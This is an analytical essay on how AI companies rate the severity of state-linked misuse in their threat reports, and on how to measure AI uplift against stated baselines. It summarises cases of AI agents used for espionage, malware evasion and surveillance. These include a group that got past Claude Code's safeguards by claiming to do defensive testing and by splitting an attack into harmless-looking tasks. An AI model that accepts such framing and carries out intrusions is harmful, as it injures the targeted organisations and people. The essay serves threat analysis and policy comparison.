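# Making AI companies' assessments of misuse severity comparable

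## What a misuse severity assessment contains

A threat report is an AI company's public account of misuse that it found and stopped on its own services. Many of the cases involve state actors, which are groups that work for a government or that the company believes are linked to one. OpenAI judged in its case study *Cyber Operation* (October 2025) that hackers who appeared to serve Chinese intelligence had mainly sought "incremental efficiency" from ChatGPT. Anthropic judged in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group's use of its model Claude marked "a fundamental shift".

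Did the events differ, or the yardsticks? The events certainly did. OpenAI's hackers asked for phishing emails and pieces of code, while Anthropic's set an AI agent to work breaking into networks. But the two companies were also asking different things. OpenAI's analysts wanted to know whether the model had given the hackers abilities beyond well-documented public techniques. Anthropic's compared the case with an attack they had found a few months earlier, in which people did more of the directing. Those questions could get different answers about one and the same event, so the verdicts alone give a reader no way of telling how much of the gap lies in what the hackers did. For that, the reader needs to know what goes into a judgment of severity, meaning how bad an operation is or could be. (An operation is one actor's connected set of activities towards a goal.)

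### What threat reports cover

The companies' own investigators write the reports. At Anthropic, a dedicated team does this work, and *Threat Intelligence* describes its method. The team picks up suspicious activity from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and open sources. It studies what the actor was doing, identifies the actor where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, and shares what it has learned with governments and others. OpenAI has published threat reports since February 2024 and had reported on more than 40 networks of accounts by the time of its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Many companies publish no such reports. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty AI companies and found that 60% of the American firms, and none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information on novel risks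 involving their products.

The two main kinds of state misuse in these reports are hacking and influence operations. Hacking ranges from sending phishing emails to stealing data from a network. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage actor whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. In an influence operation, people hide who they are while trying to sway opinion. In OpenAI's "Stop News" case, which is typical, an operation from Russia posted videos and articles under the names of invented news outlets in Africa and Britain. The reports also cover scams, surveillance and other abuses, some of them carried out by states.

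OpenAI's case studies usually have four headings: the actor, the actor's behaviour, the "completions" (what the model produced), and the impact. The last heading covers two different judgments. In the hacking cases of October 2025, OpenAI used "impact" mostly for whether the model had given the hackers any new capability. In the influence cases, it used the word for the size of the audience. For example, the main Stop News account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. A reader therefore can't use the "impact" sections to compare a hacking case with an influence case.

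### One sentence taken apart

Here is an invented sentence of the sort that might open a threat report:

> We assess with high confidence that hackers probably working for a foreign government used our model to mount a dangerous new kind of attack on several ministries.

It contains six judgments, and each needs its own evidence.

Investigators also try to identify who was responsible, using clues such as language, choice of targets and overlap with groups that others have described. In the phishing case, OpenAI noted that the operators wrote in Chinese, were interested in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, and resembled groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking. The signs from a cluster of Korean-language accounts were consistent with North Korea, but OpenAI wrote that it could not independently attribute the activity. Knowing who was responsible doesn't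 establish how bad an attack was, because a government's hackers may be clumsy and a lone criminal may do great damage. By September 2026, Anthropic had concluded that sophistication was no longer a reliable signal of who was behind an operation.

An assessment also describes what the AI did. The phrase "used our model to mount" could describe anything from correcting the grammar of an email to running commands inside a ministry's network. The company has its best evidence on this point, because it can examine the activity on its own service. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in the espionage campaign, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Such claims can still be wrong. The day after it published a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands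 of requests, often several per second. The correction greatly changed the description of what the AI did, but didn't change the attribution or the list of victims.

A misuse severity assessment includes *uplift*, the difference AI made to what an actor achieved, compared with a stated alternative. That alternative, called the *baseline*, might be no AI at all, tools that anyone can download, or another company's model. A model may do most of the work in an operation and still provide little uplift, if a free tool would have done the same work as well. It may also provide a lot of uplift by writing only a few fluent paragraphs in a language the hackers cannot write, if they could not have carried out the operation otherwise. A claim about uplift is incomplete unless it names the baseline.

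The harm is also a separate matter. "Attack" covers both attempts and successes, and "dangerous" may refer to what happened or to what could have happened. In the espionage case, Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Someone who considers the operation's reach and ambition will rate it as more severe than someone who counts only the break-ins. Either choice is defensible if the assessor states it.

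Harm and uplift are especially easy to confuse, since both seem to answer "how serious was the AI misuse?" In October 2026 OpenAI gave a Russian influence operation in Latin America 5 out of 6 for impact, as Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*. Fact-checkers and government officials had felt obliged to deny its stories. Yet the supposed think tank at its centre apparently got most of its original content from local employees, who seem not to have known that they worked for Russians. The 5 covers the whole operation, including the employees' work, so it doesn't show what the impact would have been without ChatGPT. An operation can also score low on impact and still be concerning. OpenAI put a campaign of posts against itself in the lowest impact category, having found little or no engagement with most of them, but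 wrote in the next paragraph that the operation "should raise concerns" because of whom it targeted. The two judgements are consistent, but a reader who saw only the category would miss the concern.

The remaining two judgments are about the other four. *Likelihood* is the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen; in the invented sentence, "probably" expresses it. *Analytic confidence* is how well founded a judgment is, given the quality and amount of the evidence. The two are easy to confuse, but estimates with the same likelihood can have very different analytic confidence. The chance that a fair coin lands heads is 50%, and the grounds for that figure are very strong. An analyst with almost no evidence might also put at 50% the chance that a certain group will attack a certain ministry next month. One new piece of evidence could change the analyst's estimate a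 lot.

*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, forbids US intelligence analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. The invented sentence breaks this rule, so readers can't tell whether "high confidence" applies to the identity of the hackers, the part the model played, or the newness of the attack. Anthropic was more careful in its summary of the espionage case. It attached "high confidence" to the claim that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, and used the plainer "we believe" for the claim that this was the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention.

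Weak evidence about harm also doesn't show that the harm was small. OpenAI handled this well when it assessed an operation with a public side, on social media, and a covert side, which included attempts to deceive people directly. It placed the public side at the low end of the second of six categories. It gave the covert side no rating, writing that there was not enough evidence to assess the impact.

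With its parts separated, the invented sentence might become:

> The operators probably work for a foreign government. We have moderate confidence in this, because it rests on their language, their working hours and their choice of targets. Our logs show that the model wrote the phishing emails and most of the malware. The work took days, whereas similar work took the group weeks last year with free tools. The group targeted five ministries, two of which have confirmed a break-in. We do not know what the intruders took.

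This version is duller and three or four times as long, but if one of the ministries later finds that nobody broke in, the company can correct that statement without changing the others. ODNI similarly tells analysts to keep information, assumptions and judgments separate, and to state an assumption openly when an argument depends on it. In the rewritten passage, the assumption is that the group would have kept using last year's tools.

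### Why a consistent rating can still be wrong

*Inter-rater agreement* is how much analysts agree when they rate the same cases, beyond what chance would produce. Two people who each label nine in ten cases "low" without reading them will still agree on about 82% of the cases. High agreement beyond that level means that the analysts understand the scale in the same way, but not that their ratings are right.

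In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (2019), the philosopher Tim van Gelder examines the scale that ODNI's evaluators use to grade intelligence reports. He asks whether the method is reliable and, separately, whether it is valid, meaning that the scores reflect the quality they are supposed to measure.

Raters can agree on a severity rating that is wrong. In October 2024, OpenAI placed the influence operation Stop News in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, which uses six categories to rate how far an operation spreads and what effect it has. The main reason was that the operation appeared to have partnerships with websites in Britain. The French agency VIGINUM and independent researchers later showed that these partnerships were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the websites to add content without the administrators' knowledge, and OpenAI lowered its rating.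 Another analyst using the same scale and evidence would very likely have chosen Category 3 in 2024 too, so agreement between raters would not have revealed the mistake in the evidence.

A rule can go wrong in the same way. An account called Focus Lens News had 17,000 followers on X. Someone had opened it in 2014 under a different name, posted for three days and then left it silent for almost ten years. OpenAI considers this pattern typical of accounts that someone has taken over and put to new use. A rule that equated follower count with audience would be easy to apply consistently, but it would give the wrong answer for this account.

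Statements of likelihood can be tested more directly, by checking the analyst's *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. About eight in ten of the things an analyst calls 80% likely should turn out to be true. Measuring this requires many judgments with known outcomes. Aforecast such as "There will be another attack on this ministry within a year" can be checked this way, but "This was a Category 3 operation" can't, at least not in the same way, because it is a classification and no later event settles it. So a company's analysts could be well calibrated and agree with one another perfectly, yet still produce severity ratings that mean something different from another company's.

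### Who needs ratings they can compare

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) addresses its findings to industry, governments, civil society and the public. These readers want different things from a severity rating.

Governments have to decide which threats to address first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose advisory panel has members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, lists growing evidence of AI in real cyberattacks among the main developments since its previous edition. It cites AI companies' analyses indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI in their operations. An official who wants to know whether the problem is getting worse, and how fast, therefore needs the companies' words to mean the same thing from one report to the next. US intelligence partly addresses disagreement between its own agencies through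 ODNI's standards, which say that significant differences between two agencies' judgments should be brought to the customer's attention. Readers of the two AI companies' verdicts from autumn 2025 had to notice the difference and look for the explanation themselves.

Defenders, the people who protect an organisation's networks, have to decide where to put their limited time. If hackers are doing familiar things a little faster, the familiar defences deserve that time and money. Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion from its case and told the security community to assume that a fundamental change had occurred. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later paper by Anthropic staff (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), tries to give defenders something more precise. It matches the activity of 832 banned accounts to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that cyberattackers use, and gives each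 account a risk score from 0 to 100. The team also gave some of the results to the telecoms company Verizon for its yearly report on data breaches. The score ranks cases by how much attention they deserve, and the team warns that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

AI companies need to know how urgently to act on each other's findings, because the same actors turn up on several services. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an influence operation, and OpenAI worked out from the published account that it was run by an actor OpenAI had disrupted the year before. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model. When two companies each have evidence about part of the same operation, they can combine it far more easily if both have used the same terms to record what the AI did and what harm followed.

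Finally, some people follow the whole industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) notes which misuse reports Anthropic had published. Counting such reports doesn't require a common measure of severity, but following a trend without one is much harder. Guru and colleagues found that, among accounts Anthropic banned, the share rated medium risk or above on the company's own scale rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year ending in March 2026. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. OpenAI's October 2025 report described its hacking cases without scoring them, so nobody can compare them with Anthropic's to see whether the same trend was occurring among ChatGPT users.

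## What the companies have said about state actors, 2024 to 2026

OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic have all published accounts of state-linked hackers who used AI. The earliest assessments describe modest help with existing work, and the latest come from November 2026, the month Google published *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026). Hackers handed more and more of their work to AI over those years, but the companies' assessments of severity didn't rise steadily in step, and one of Google's was milder than the one before.

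### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI published its first report on state actors in February 2024, alongside one from Microsoft. The two companies had found five hacking groups using OpenAI's models: two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups asked for translations, help with code, drafts of phishing emails, and research on their targets. OpenAI judged that GPT-4 gave such groups only limited, incremental help beyond what tools without AI could do. Microsoft had seen no particularly new techniques. It also proposed names for the ways hackers use language models, such as "LLM-assisted social engineering", which OpenAI was still using to sort its cases in October 2025.

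The case of "incremental efficiency" dates from that October. The operators overlapped with a Chinese group that Volexity calls UTA0388 and Proofpoint calls UNK_DROPPITCH. At least one operator had registered with ChatGPT using an email address that, according to public reports, had also sent phishing messages. The group was interested in Taiwan's semiconductor firms, American universities and think tanks, and organisations linked to critics of the Chinese Communist Party.

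These operators used ChatGPT to write phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese. A typical email was short and formally polite, and purported to come from an academic or a conference organiser. The operators often adjusted the tone or swapped in regional terms, but left implausible contact details in the signature. They also asked ChatGPT for pieces of software for controlling an infected computer remotely, and for help setting up ordinary scanning tools. Some of the code resembled malware that Volexity and Proofpoint were already tracking. OpenAI considered the developers "technically competent but unsophisticated". They discussed the finer points of encryption with the model but then protected their traffic with a single fixed key.

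OpenAI judged that the group wanted "linguistic fluency, localization, and persistence" from the model, meaning fewer language mistakes and quicker repairs when something failed. OpenAI named no victims. It noticed that the operators were looking into mass phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. The program they had in mind would read web pages, list targets and write to each one about something that interested them. OpenAI couldn't confirm whether they ever built it, so its assessment covers the group's use of ChatGPT and perhaps only part of its use of AI.

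OpenAI judged two other hacking cases in the same report in much the same words. The Korean-language operators, whose activity overlapped with a phishing campaign against foreign embassies and similar targets in South Korea, used each account for one narrow task. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malware in that campaign or given the operators "novel capabilities". It reached the same conclusion about a Russian-speaking criminal, some of whose requests required deep knowledge of Windows. OpenAI therefore gave much the same assessment of an expert criminal as of a spy who mishandled encryption keys.

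OpenAI also banned users who appeared to work for parts of the Chinese state and wanted help with surveillance. One asked for promotional material and project plans for a "probe" that would scan social media for political, ethnic and religious content. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn when people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk were travelling. Neither asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't verify that any agency had used either system. It attributed the activity to individuals rather than institutions, and called its findings a "limited snapshot".

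### Google

Google's Threat Intelligence Group studies both the use of Google's own model, Gemini, and malware found elsewhere. By 2026, it was also drawing on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident response unit. Its reports therefore cover attacks that used other companies' models. In January 2025, it found that hackers used Gemini to be more productive, not to gain new capabilities.

Ten months later, the same group announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" in Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025). Sandra Joyce, who runs threat intelligence at Google, presented the finding in *Recent advances in how threat actors use AI tools* as a move beyond "using AI solely for productivity gains". The evidence was five malicious programs that contained prompts or sent requests to a language model while running. Google listed three as in real use and two as experimental.

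The only state actor in the five cases behind the new phase was APT28, a group backed by the Russian government. (APT is short for "advanced persistent threat", a common label for state hacking groups.) APT28 used a program against Ukraine that posed as an image generator while sending requests to an openly available Chinese model. The model returned commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents, and the program ran them without anyone checking them. Google had never before seen malware query a language model in a live operation. But another of the five programs, which used Gemini to rewrite its code so that antivirus software wouldn't recognise it, still had its self-updating function switched off, and Google judged that it could not yet break into anything.

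The same report describes much state hacking that Google didn't regard as new. A suspected Chinese group used Gemini at several stages of an intrusion, from studying its targets to extracting data, and got help with cloud systems it didn't know well. North Korean hackers used it to look for ways to steal cryptocurrency. An Iranian group, APT42, tried to build a tool that would answer plain-language questions about sensitive personal data, such as who owned a phone number or where someone had travelled. Google likened all these cases to its January findings on "productivity vs. novel capabilities".

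Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published that February, gave a milder assessment, saying that Google had not yet seen state hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape". The Chinese group APT31 had posed as a security researcher and asked Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses in particular American targets. UNC795, another Chinese group, consulted Gemini about its code several days a week and used it to create a tool for finding flaws in software. (UNC marks a group that Google hasn't yet tied to a known one.) Google could also see more of what happened after groups used Gemini. One Chinese actor compiled details on people in Pakistan and soon afterwards included similar targets in a campaign. Hackers were also increasingly interested in AI agents, meaning models that carry out a series of steps with tools and little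 supervision. Google knew of a tool advertised as creating such agents, but had no evidence of its capabilities in real attacks.

That had changed by May, when Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a move from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of AI. A suspected Chinese actor had used AI agents against a Japanese technology company and a cybersecurity platform in East Asia. One tool recorded what the agents had learned about the targets' systems and chose what to try next, while another looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real. Google wrote that the model was "no longer merely a passive advisor". Its account of this case covers reconnaissance and testing but does not mention a successful break-in. The scale was clearer in the case of the North Korean group APT45, which sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and test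 ways of exploiting them. Google thought this work would be impractical without AI.

In the September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", analysts wrote that hackers had "moved beyond simple prompt-based LLM interactions", according to Gizmodo's *Silicon Valley’s AI Agent Push Has Been Paying Off—for Cybercriminals*. Their main state case was UNC6508, a group whose targets match China's strategic interests. It had run an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, which gave it free computing power and left less of a trail than a commercial service would have. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* calls the group's campaign against American medical facilities major. But a criminal carried out the fastest operation in Google's report, using AI agents to plan, build and execute a mass theft of passwords in less than six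 hours.

The strongest assessment so far concerns hackers who are not known to be state actors. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that Google called the November findings a critical inflection point. The hackers' system watched for security updates to widely used software, identified the flaw each update repaired, and attacked sites that hadn't installed it yet, with no person involved at any stage of the intrusion. Google inferred from comments in the code that the hackers spoke Russian, but it named no group or government. The same report mentions a Chinese group that was building an automated attack system, probably for espionage. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) for November is subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold", which a hurried reader could easily mistake for an assessment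 of governments.

### Anthropic

In August 2025 Anthropic described a Chinese actor who had used Claude for nine months against critical infrastructure in Vietnam, at almost every stage of the attacks. It also described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. This was the earlier attack against which Anthropic measured its best-known case, the espionage campaign of GTG-1002. (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, Anthropic's label for actors who misuse AI.)

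Anthropic detected that campaign in September 2025. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attempting the break-ins. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Once they chose a target, Claude examined its systems, looked for weaknesses and tested them. Where it got in, it collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. These tasks are the basis for Anthropic's estimate that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

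In September 2026 Anthropic reported that this way of working had spread to every type of actor it investigated, including lone individuals. It described two espionage groups at length.

The first, GTG-20006, is the Russian actor whose agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. Anthropic's attribution fits public reports linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with a special interest in drones. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the software for a drone's vision system, and spent several days reverse-engineering it. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi in hotels, to reach particular guests. Microsoft had already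 reported on this method in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

AI had a part in every stage. It helped to select targets, though people still made each decision about whom to target. It also built and ran the phishing system, carried out some of the intrusions directly, and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The operator mainly refined the instructions behind the automated work. Anthropic concluded that, "at least in theory", AI "has inverted the cost back onto defenders", because attackers can now adapt quickly to new ways of detecting malware, which used to slow them down.

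GTG-10007's operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha. Two were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. They targeted roughly fifty organisations, including government agencies in several countries. They took students' personal data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems, and obtained names, telephone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says the material collected matched the priorities of state intelligence, but doesn't name any agency that employed the group.

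Here a lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. Records of targets and stolen passwords carried over from one session to the next. Thirteen agents gathered public military and political material on a schedule, with nobody present. Other agents searched the software of security devices for unknown flaws, wrote code to exploit them and tested it on copies in a laboratory. One of these efforts yielded more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. Anthropic concluded that Claude helped to "meaningfully accelerate" this kind of research. It also found that the operators reserved their hands-on work for victims inside China.

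The same report covers government surveillance. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that collected data from the country's mobile operators and compiled dossiers on people. Iranian actors built a browser extension that gathered the identities of social media users. In China, an intelligence office for religious affairs that had once needed many teams of analysts could now produce thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Chinese officials also used Claude to judge how politically sensitive people's posts were and to pick out people for "control", which could mean coercive questioning. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Mali's government went on to run its system with other models.

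### The verdicts side by side

The table sorts the state-linked cases by four roles for AI. *Advice* is answering questions, analysing material and drafting text. *Tool building* is writing or repairing software for later use. In *execution*, the model's output acts directly on a victim's systems. In *orchestration*, the model also plans steps and directs other tools or agents. The harm column lists the harm that the companies reported for the whole operation, whether or not AI caused it.

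| Report | Actor | AI's role | Harm observed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Microsoft, February 2024 | Five groups from four countries | Advice, some tool building | None reported | Limited, incremental help |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Chinese-language operators (UTA0388) | Advice, tool building | None reported | "incremental efficiency" |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Korean-language operators | Advice, tool building | None traced to the model | No "novel capabilities" |
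| Google, November 2025 | APT28 (Russia) | Execution | Malware in use against Ukraine; victims not counted | "new operational phase" |
| Google, November 2025 | Suspected Chinese group in cloud systems | Advice | An intrusion; losses not stated | "productivity vs. novel capabilities" |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | GTG-1002 (China) | Execution, orchestration | About 30 targets, a handful of break-ins | "a fundamental shift" |
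| Google, February 2026 | APT31, UNC795 (China) | Advice, tool building | None reported | No "breakthrough capabilities" |
| Google, May 2026 | Suspected Chinese actor, Japanese target | Execution, orchestration | Probing; no break-in reported | "no longer merely a passive advisor" |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | GTG-20006 (Russia) | All four | Over 20 targets; mail from at least eight organisations; 300,000 identity records | "inverted the cost back onto defenders" |
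| Anthropic, September 2026 | GTG-10007 (Chinese-speaking) | All four | About 50 targets; students' and citizens' data | "meaningfully accelerate" |
| Axios on Anthropic, September 2026 | Chinese religious affairs office | Advice | Thousands of investigations a month | Cheaper and more efficient |

### How similar the cases are

Much of the contrast between OpenAI's and Anthropic's assessments in autumn 2025 comes from differences in what the hackers did. An analyst using the same scale for UTA0388 and GTG-1002 would almost certainly have rated GTG-1002 as the larger change, because in that case the model itself carried out the intrusion.

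Google's reports give some reason to think that OpenAI wasn't simply more relaxed than others. Google's analysts wrote of "productivity gains", which means nearly the same as "incremental efficiency", for Chinese groups that used Gemini much as UTA0388 had used ChatGPT. In the table, the companies generally report modest gains where people asked for advice or code and did the rest themselves. They mostly describe a shift or a new phase where AI acted on the victim's systems. Eleven cases, all of which the companies chose to publish, can't establish a rule, but in these cases the wording matches the AI's role much more closely than it matches the harm.

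Harm had little effect on how Anthropic described GTG-1002, the Chinese group, and GTG-20006, the Russian one. The Russian group's known thefts, including identity records for hundreds of thousands of people, are far better documented than anything Anthropic reported about the Chinese group. Yet Anthropic called the Chinese case a fundamental shift. That case came first, and by the time of the second, Anthropic regarded the method as widespread. Anthropic writes that "autonomy and harm are separate axes", and several of the most serious break-ins in its September report came from operations in which a person directed every step.

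Some cases remain similar even after allowing for the AI's role, including two in Google's November 2025 report. APT28's malware had a model generate commands for gathering system information and copying files, and the suspected Chinese group asked Gemini for commands to list parts of a cloud system. The commands were unremarkable in both cases, but the malware requested and ran its commands automatically, whereas in the Chinese case a person was between the model and the victim. Google had a reason to treat that difference as important, because software that gets new instructions each time is harder to recognise. But the terms "new operational phase" and "productivity" suggest a much wider gap than the difference in what the model supplied.

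The next two cases are even more alike, though neither program has a known link to a state. In November 2025, Google counted the unfinished program that prompted Gemini to rewrite its code among the signs of a new phase. In February 2026, Google reported another program, which prompted Gemini for the code of its second stage. Google called the two techniques similar, but this time wrote that experiments of this kind had not brought "revolutionary paradigm shifts". Both statements can be true, because a new phase needn't be a revolution. Still, someone who read only the February report would be less alarmed than someone who read only the November one, even though the evidence was much the same.

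Google also gave different assessments of two groups that used Hexstrike, a tool that lets a model operate security software. In February, Google described APT31 trying it out while having Gemini analyse American targets, and found no breakthrough. In May, the suspected Chinese actor used it against the Japanese company, and Google wrote of a "significant evolution". The second group's agents chose between tools by themselves, but Google reported no break-in in either case. The groups therefore differed in how far they had automated their work, not in what they are known to have obtained.

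The companies' findings agree most closely on technique. OpenAI found "no evidence of new tactics" in its hacking cases of October 2025. Eleven months later Anthropic wrote that none of the operations in its own report had depended on an entirely new technique, and that the attackers had used familiar methods such as stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched software. OpenAI's finding supports a verdict of incremental efficiency, while Anthropic argued that "the economics of the attacks have changed" because AI now did work that used to require a well-funded team. These conclusions are compatible because the operations were very different in scale. But if OpenAI's analysts had asked only their usual question about GTG-20006, whether the model enabled anything beyond well-known techniques, their answer could have made one of the most damaging cases in the table seem unremarkable.

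Anthropic's staff have made a similarly restrained judgment about surveillance. According to Axios, Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at the company, thinks that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The change in cost is at least as striking here as in the hacking cases, with one office replacing many teams of analysts. Anthropic's account of hacking presented lower costs as the main change, one that made previously marginal victims worth attacking, while Klein mentions them alongside the point that governments' targets have stayed much the same. He may well be right about the targets, but that leaves open how many more of those people an office can investigate when it produces thousands of reports a month.

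## The comparison behind the words "incremental" and "escalation"

Every verdict in the table above compares an operation with a baseline, though the companies seldom state what it is. "Incremental" means a small change from a baseline, and "escalation" also implies one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use different baselines.

In October 2025, OpenAI asked whether its models had given a Russian-speaking criminal anything he could not have found in "multiple publicly available resources". It used similar wording for the Korean-language operators. The phrase doesn't specify which resources count. In February 2024, OpenAI had compared GPT-4 with public tools that don't use AI. By late 2025, anyone could download a capable AI model, so a finding that OpenAI's models added nothing new might mean that ordinary software could have provided the same help, or that another AI model could have.

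In September 2026, Anthropic defined uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". Its investigators look for that difference in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But the same definition also calls uplift a "capability boost", which is different from added harm. A group whose abilities have doubled may do no extra harm, for instance if its target has just moved to a better-protected system.

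Google distinguishes productivity gains from new kinds of tools. When Joyce wrote that hackers had moved beyond productivity, the evidence included malware that can take commands from an AI model instead of the hackers' own server. This distinction depends on how hackers use AI and hardly at all on how much they gain from it. A group with a clumsy AI-driven program therefore belongs to the "new phase", but one that only uses a chatbot to work ten times faster does not.

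### Uplift as a difference between two outcomes

Let Y(m) be the outcome of an operation in which an actor uses a company's model, and Y(b) the outcome the same actor would have reached with some baseline b. The uplift over that baseline is

U(b) = Y(m) − Y(b)

The outcome could be the number of break-ins, the amount of stolen data or the money lost. For hours of work, where less is better for the attacker, dividing the baseline figure by the figure with AI is more natural and gives a speed-up.

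Only Y(m) happens, because the actor did use the model. Nobody can observe what the same people would have achieved against the same targets in the same month without it. Even Y(m) is often only partly visible. For example, OpenAI's analysts saw the criminal's requests for code but could not verify what he did outside ChatGPT.

Someone therefore has to estimate Y(b). Investigators can look at the group's earlier operations, but the group may have hired people or picked easier targets since then. They can look at similar groups that don't use AI, but the groups that adopted AI first may already have been more ambitious. They can ask experts how long the work would have taken without AI. Researchers can also run an experiment in which only half the volunteers get AI, and use the other half's results to estimate Y(b). This is the soundest method, but it gives an average for volunteers, not the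 figure for a particular group of hackers.

Any error in the estimate of how long a job would have taken without AI produces a proportional error in the uplift. An analyst who estimates that a 40-hour job would have taken 400 hours without AI will calculate a tenfold speed-up. If the true figure was 200 hours, the speed-up was fivefold, and the analyst could not detect the mistake from the company's logs.

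### One job, several baselines

Suppose a group wants to break into a ministry's email system. Experts would need 400 hours without AI, 60 hours with the best *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download, run and modify), and 40 hours with the company's model. A novice could never do it alone, but could with the company's model.

| Who does the job | Without the company's model | With it | Accurate description |
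|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who otherwise have no AI | 400 hours | 40 hours | A tenfold gain |
| Experts who otherwise use the open-weight model | 60 hours | 40 hours | A 1.5-fold gain |
| A novice who otherwise works alone | Never finishes | Finishes | A new capability |

All three descriptions fit the same facts. An analyst who reported only the middle row could fairly write "incremental efficiency", and one who reported only the bottom row could fairly write that AI had made espionage possible for amateurs.

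The no-AI baseline shows how much AI as a whole has helped attackers, which is useful to a government asking how far the threat has grown. It poorly predicts what would happen if the company banned the group, because few hackers would go back to doing everything by hand. For example, the phishing group that OpenAI banned was already looking into DeepSeek.

Public tools seem a more realistic alternative, but they are no longer easy to separate from AI. The category used to mean search engines, scanners and code that other hackers had shared, but it now also includes PentAGI, a free framework for running AI agents that attack networks. Anthropic found that several of the groups in its September report had used such frameworks.

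An open-weight baseline is more precise, since an analyst can name the model and test it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends this comparison for judging new open-weight releases, arguing that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. It also notes that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers compared one of their own open-weight models with three others, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's o3 that did not refuse requests. The o3 version represented the most an attacker could get from a closed model by tricking it.

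When the baseline is a rival's model, every company can truthfully report almost no uplift. Suppose three companies each sell a model that lets the group do the job in 40 hours. If one company bans the group, the group switches to another company's model and loses nothing. If all three ban it, the job takes 60 hours again. Each model's uplift is zero when measured separately, but the three together save the group 20 hours, so adding up the companies' separate findings would hide the effect of their combined action.

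For a novice, the most important baseline is hiring an expert. At $100 an hour, 400 hours of expert work cost $40,000, while an expert using the open-weight model would charge $6,000 for the same job. The "new capability" is therefore worth $6,000 to a novice who knows whom to hire, and much more to one who is afraid to ask. The bottom row of the table hardly matters for an intelligence agency with its own staff.

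### When the free models improve

Suppose the group has 1,200 expert hours to spend each year and each finished job does the same amount of harm. A year later, the open-weight model has cut the job to 30 hours and the company's model to 25.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs without AI | 3 | 3 |
| Jobs with the open-weight model | 20 | 40 |
| Jobs with the company's model | 30 | 48 |
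| Uplift over the open-weight model | 10 jobs (1.5-fold) | 8 jobs (1.2-fold) |

The company could now more justifiably call its model's contribution "incremental", even though the group breaks into 60% more ministries. A series of reports using this baseline would make the problem seem to be shrinking.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models on hacking tasks and simulated company networks. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, but an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far into the network.

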